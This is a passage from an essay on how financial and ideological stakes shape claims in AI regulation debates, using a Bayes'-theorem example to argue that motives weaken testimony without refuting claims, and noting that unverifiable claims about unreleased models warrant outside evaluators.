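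Even people at the same company can differ on regulation. Brockman founded the political fund Leading the Future with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Texas Public Radio says the fund supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who want regulation. Altman, Brockman's chief executive, says he would welcome federal safety requirements. Anthropic leads an effort to match the spending of Andreessen and his allies, according to The Standard.

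Campaigners and critics have less money at stake, but their interests can matter just as much to them. A safety institute may lose its grants if donors decide that AI is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and a skeptic with a popular newsletter could lose readers by saying that the models now work. People's beliefs may also come before their interests. Someone may take a job in AI safety because they fear extinction, or invest in chips because they expect AI to succeed.

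A person's financial interest in a claim makes their testimony weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a chip maker would oppose a slowdown 95% of the time if it were a bad idea and 90% of the time if it were a good one. By Bayes' theorem, his opposition multiplies the odds that it is a bad idea by only 1.06. Listeners should therefore give his opposition almost no weight, but his motive gives them no reason to conclude that a slowdown is a good idea. Treating motives as refutations would also lead to a contradiction, because Huang's chip sales would prove that AI should slow down and Anthropic's share sale would prove that it shouldn't.

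A conflict of interest also matters less when outsiders can check the claim. Anyone can examine LeCun's argument about compounding errors, so it makes little difference that he has a rival approach to sell. But Anthropic keeps secret most of the evidence for its account of how fast its unreleased models are improving, so its stake in the answer is a good reason to want evaluators with full access.
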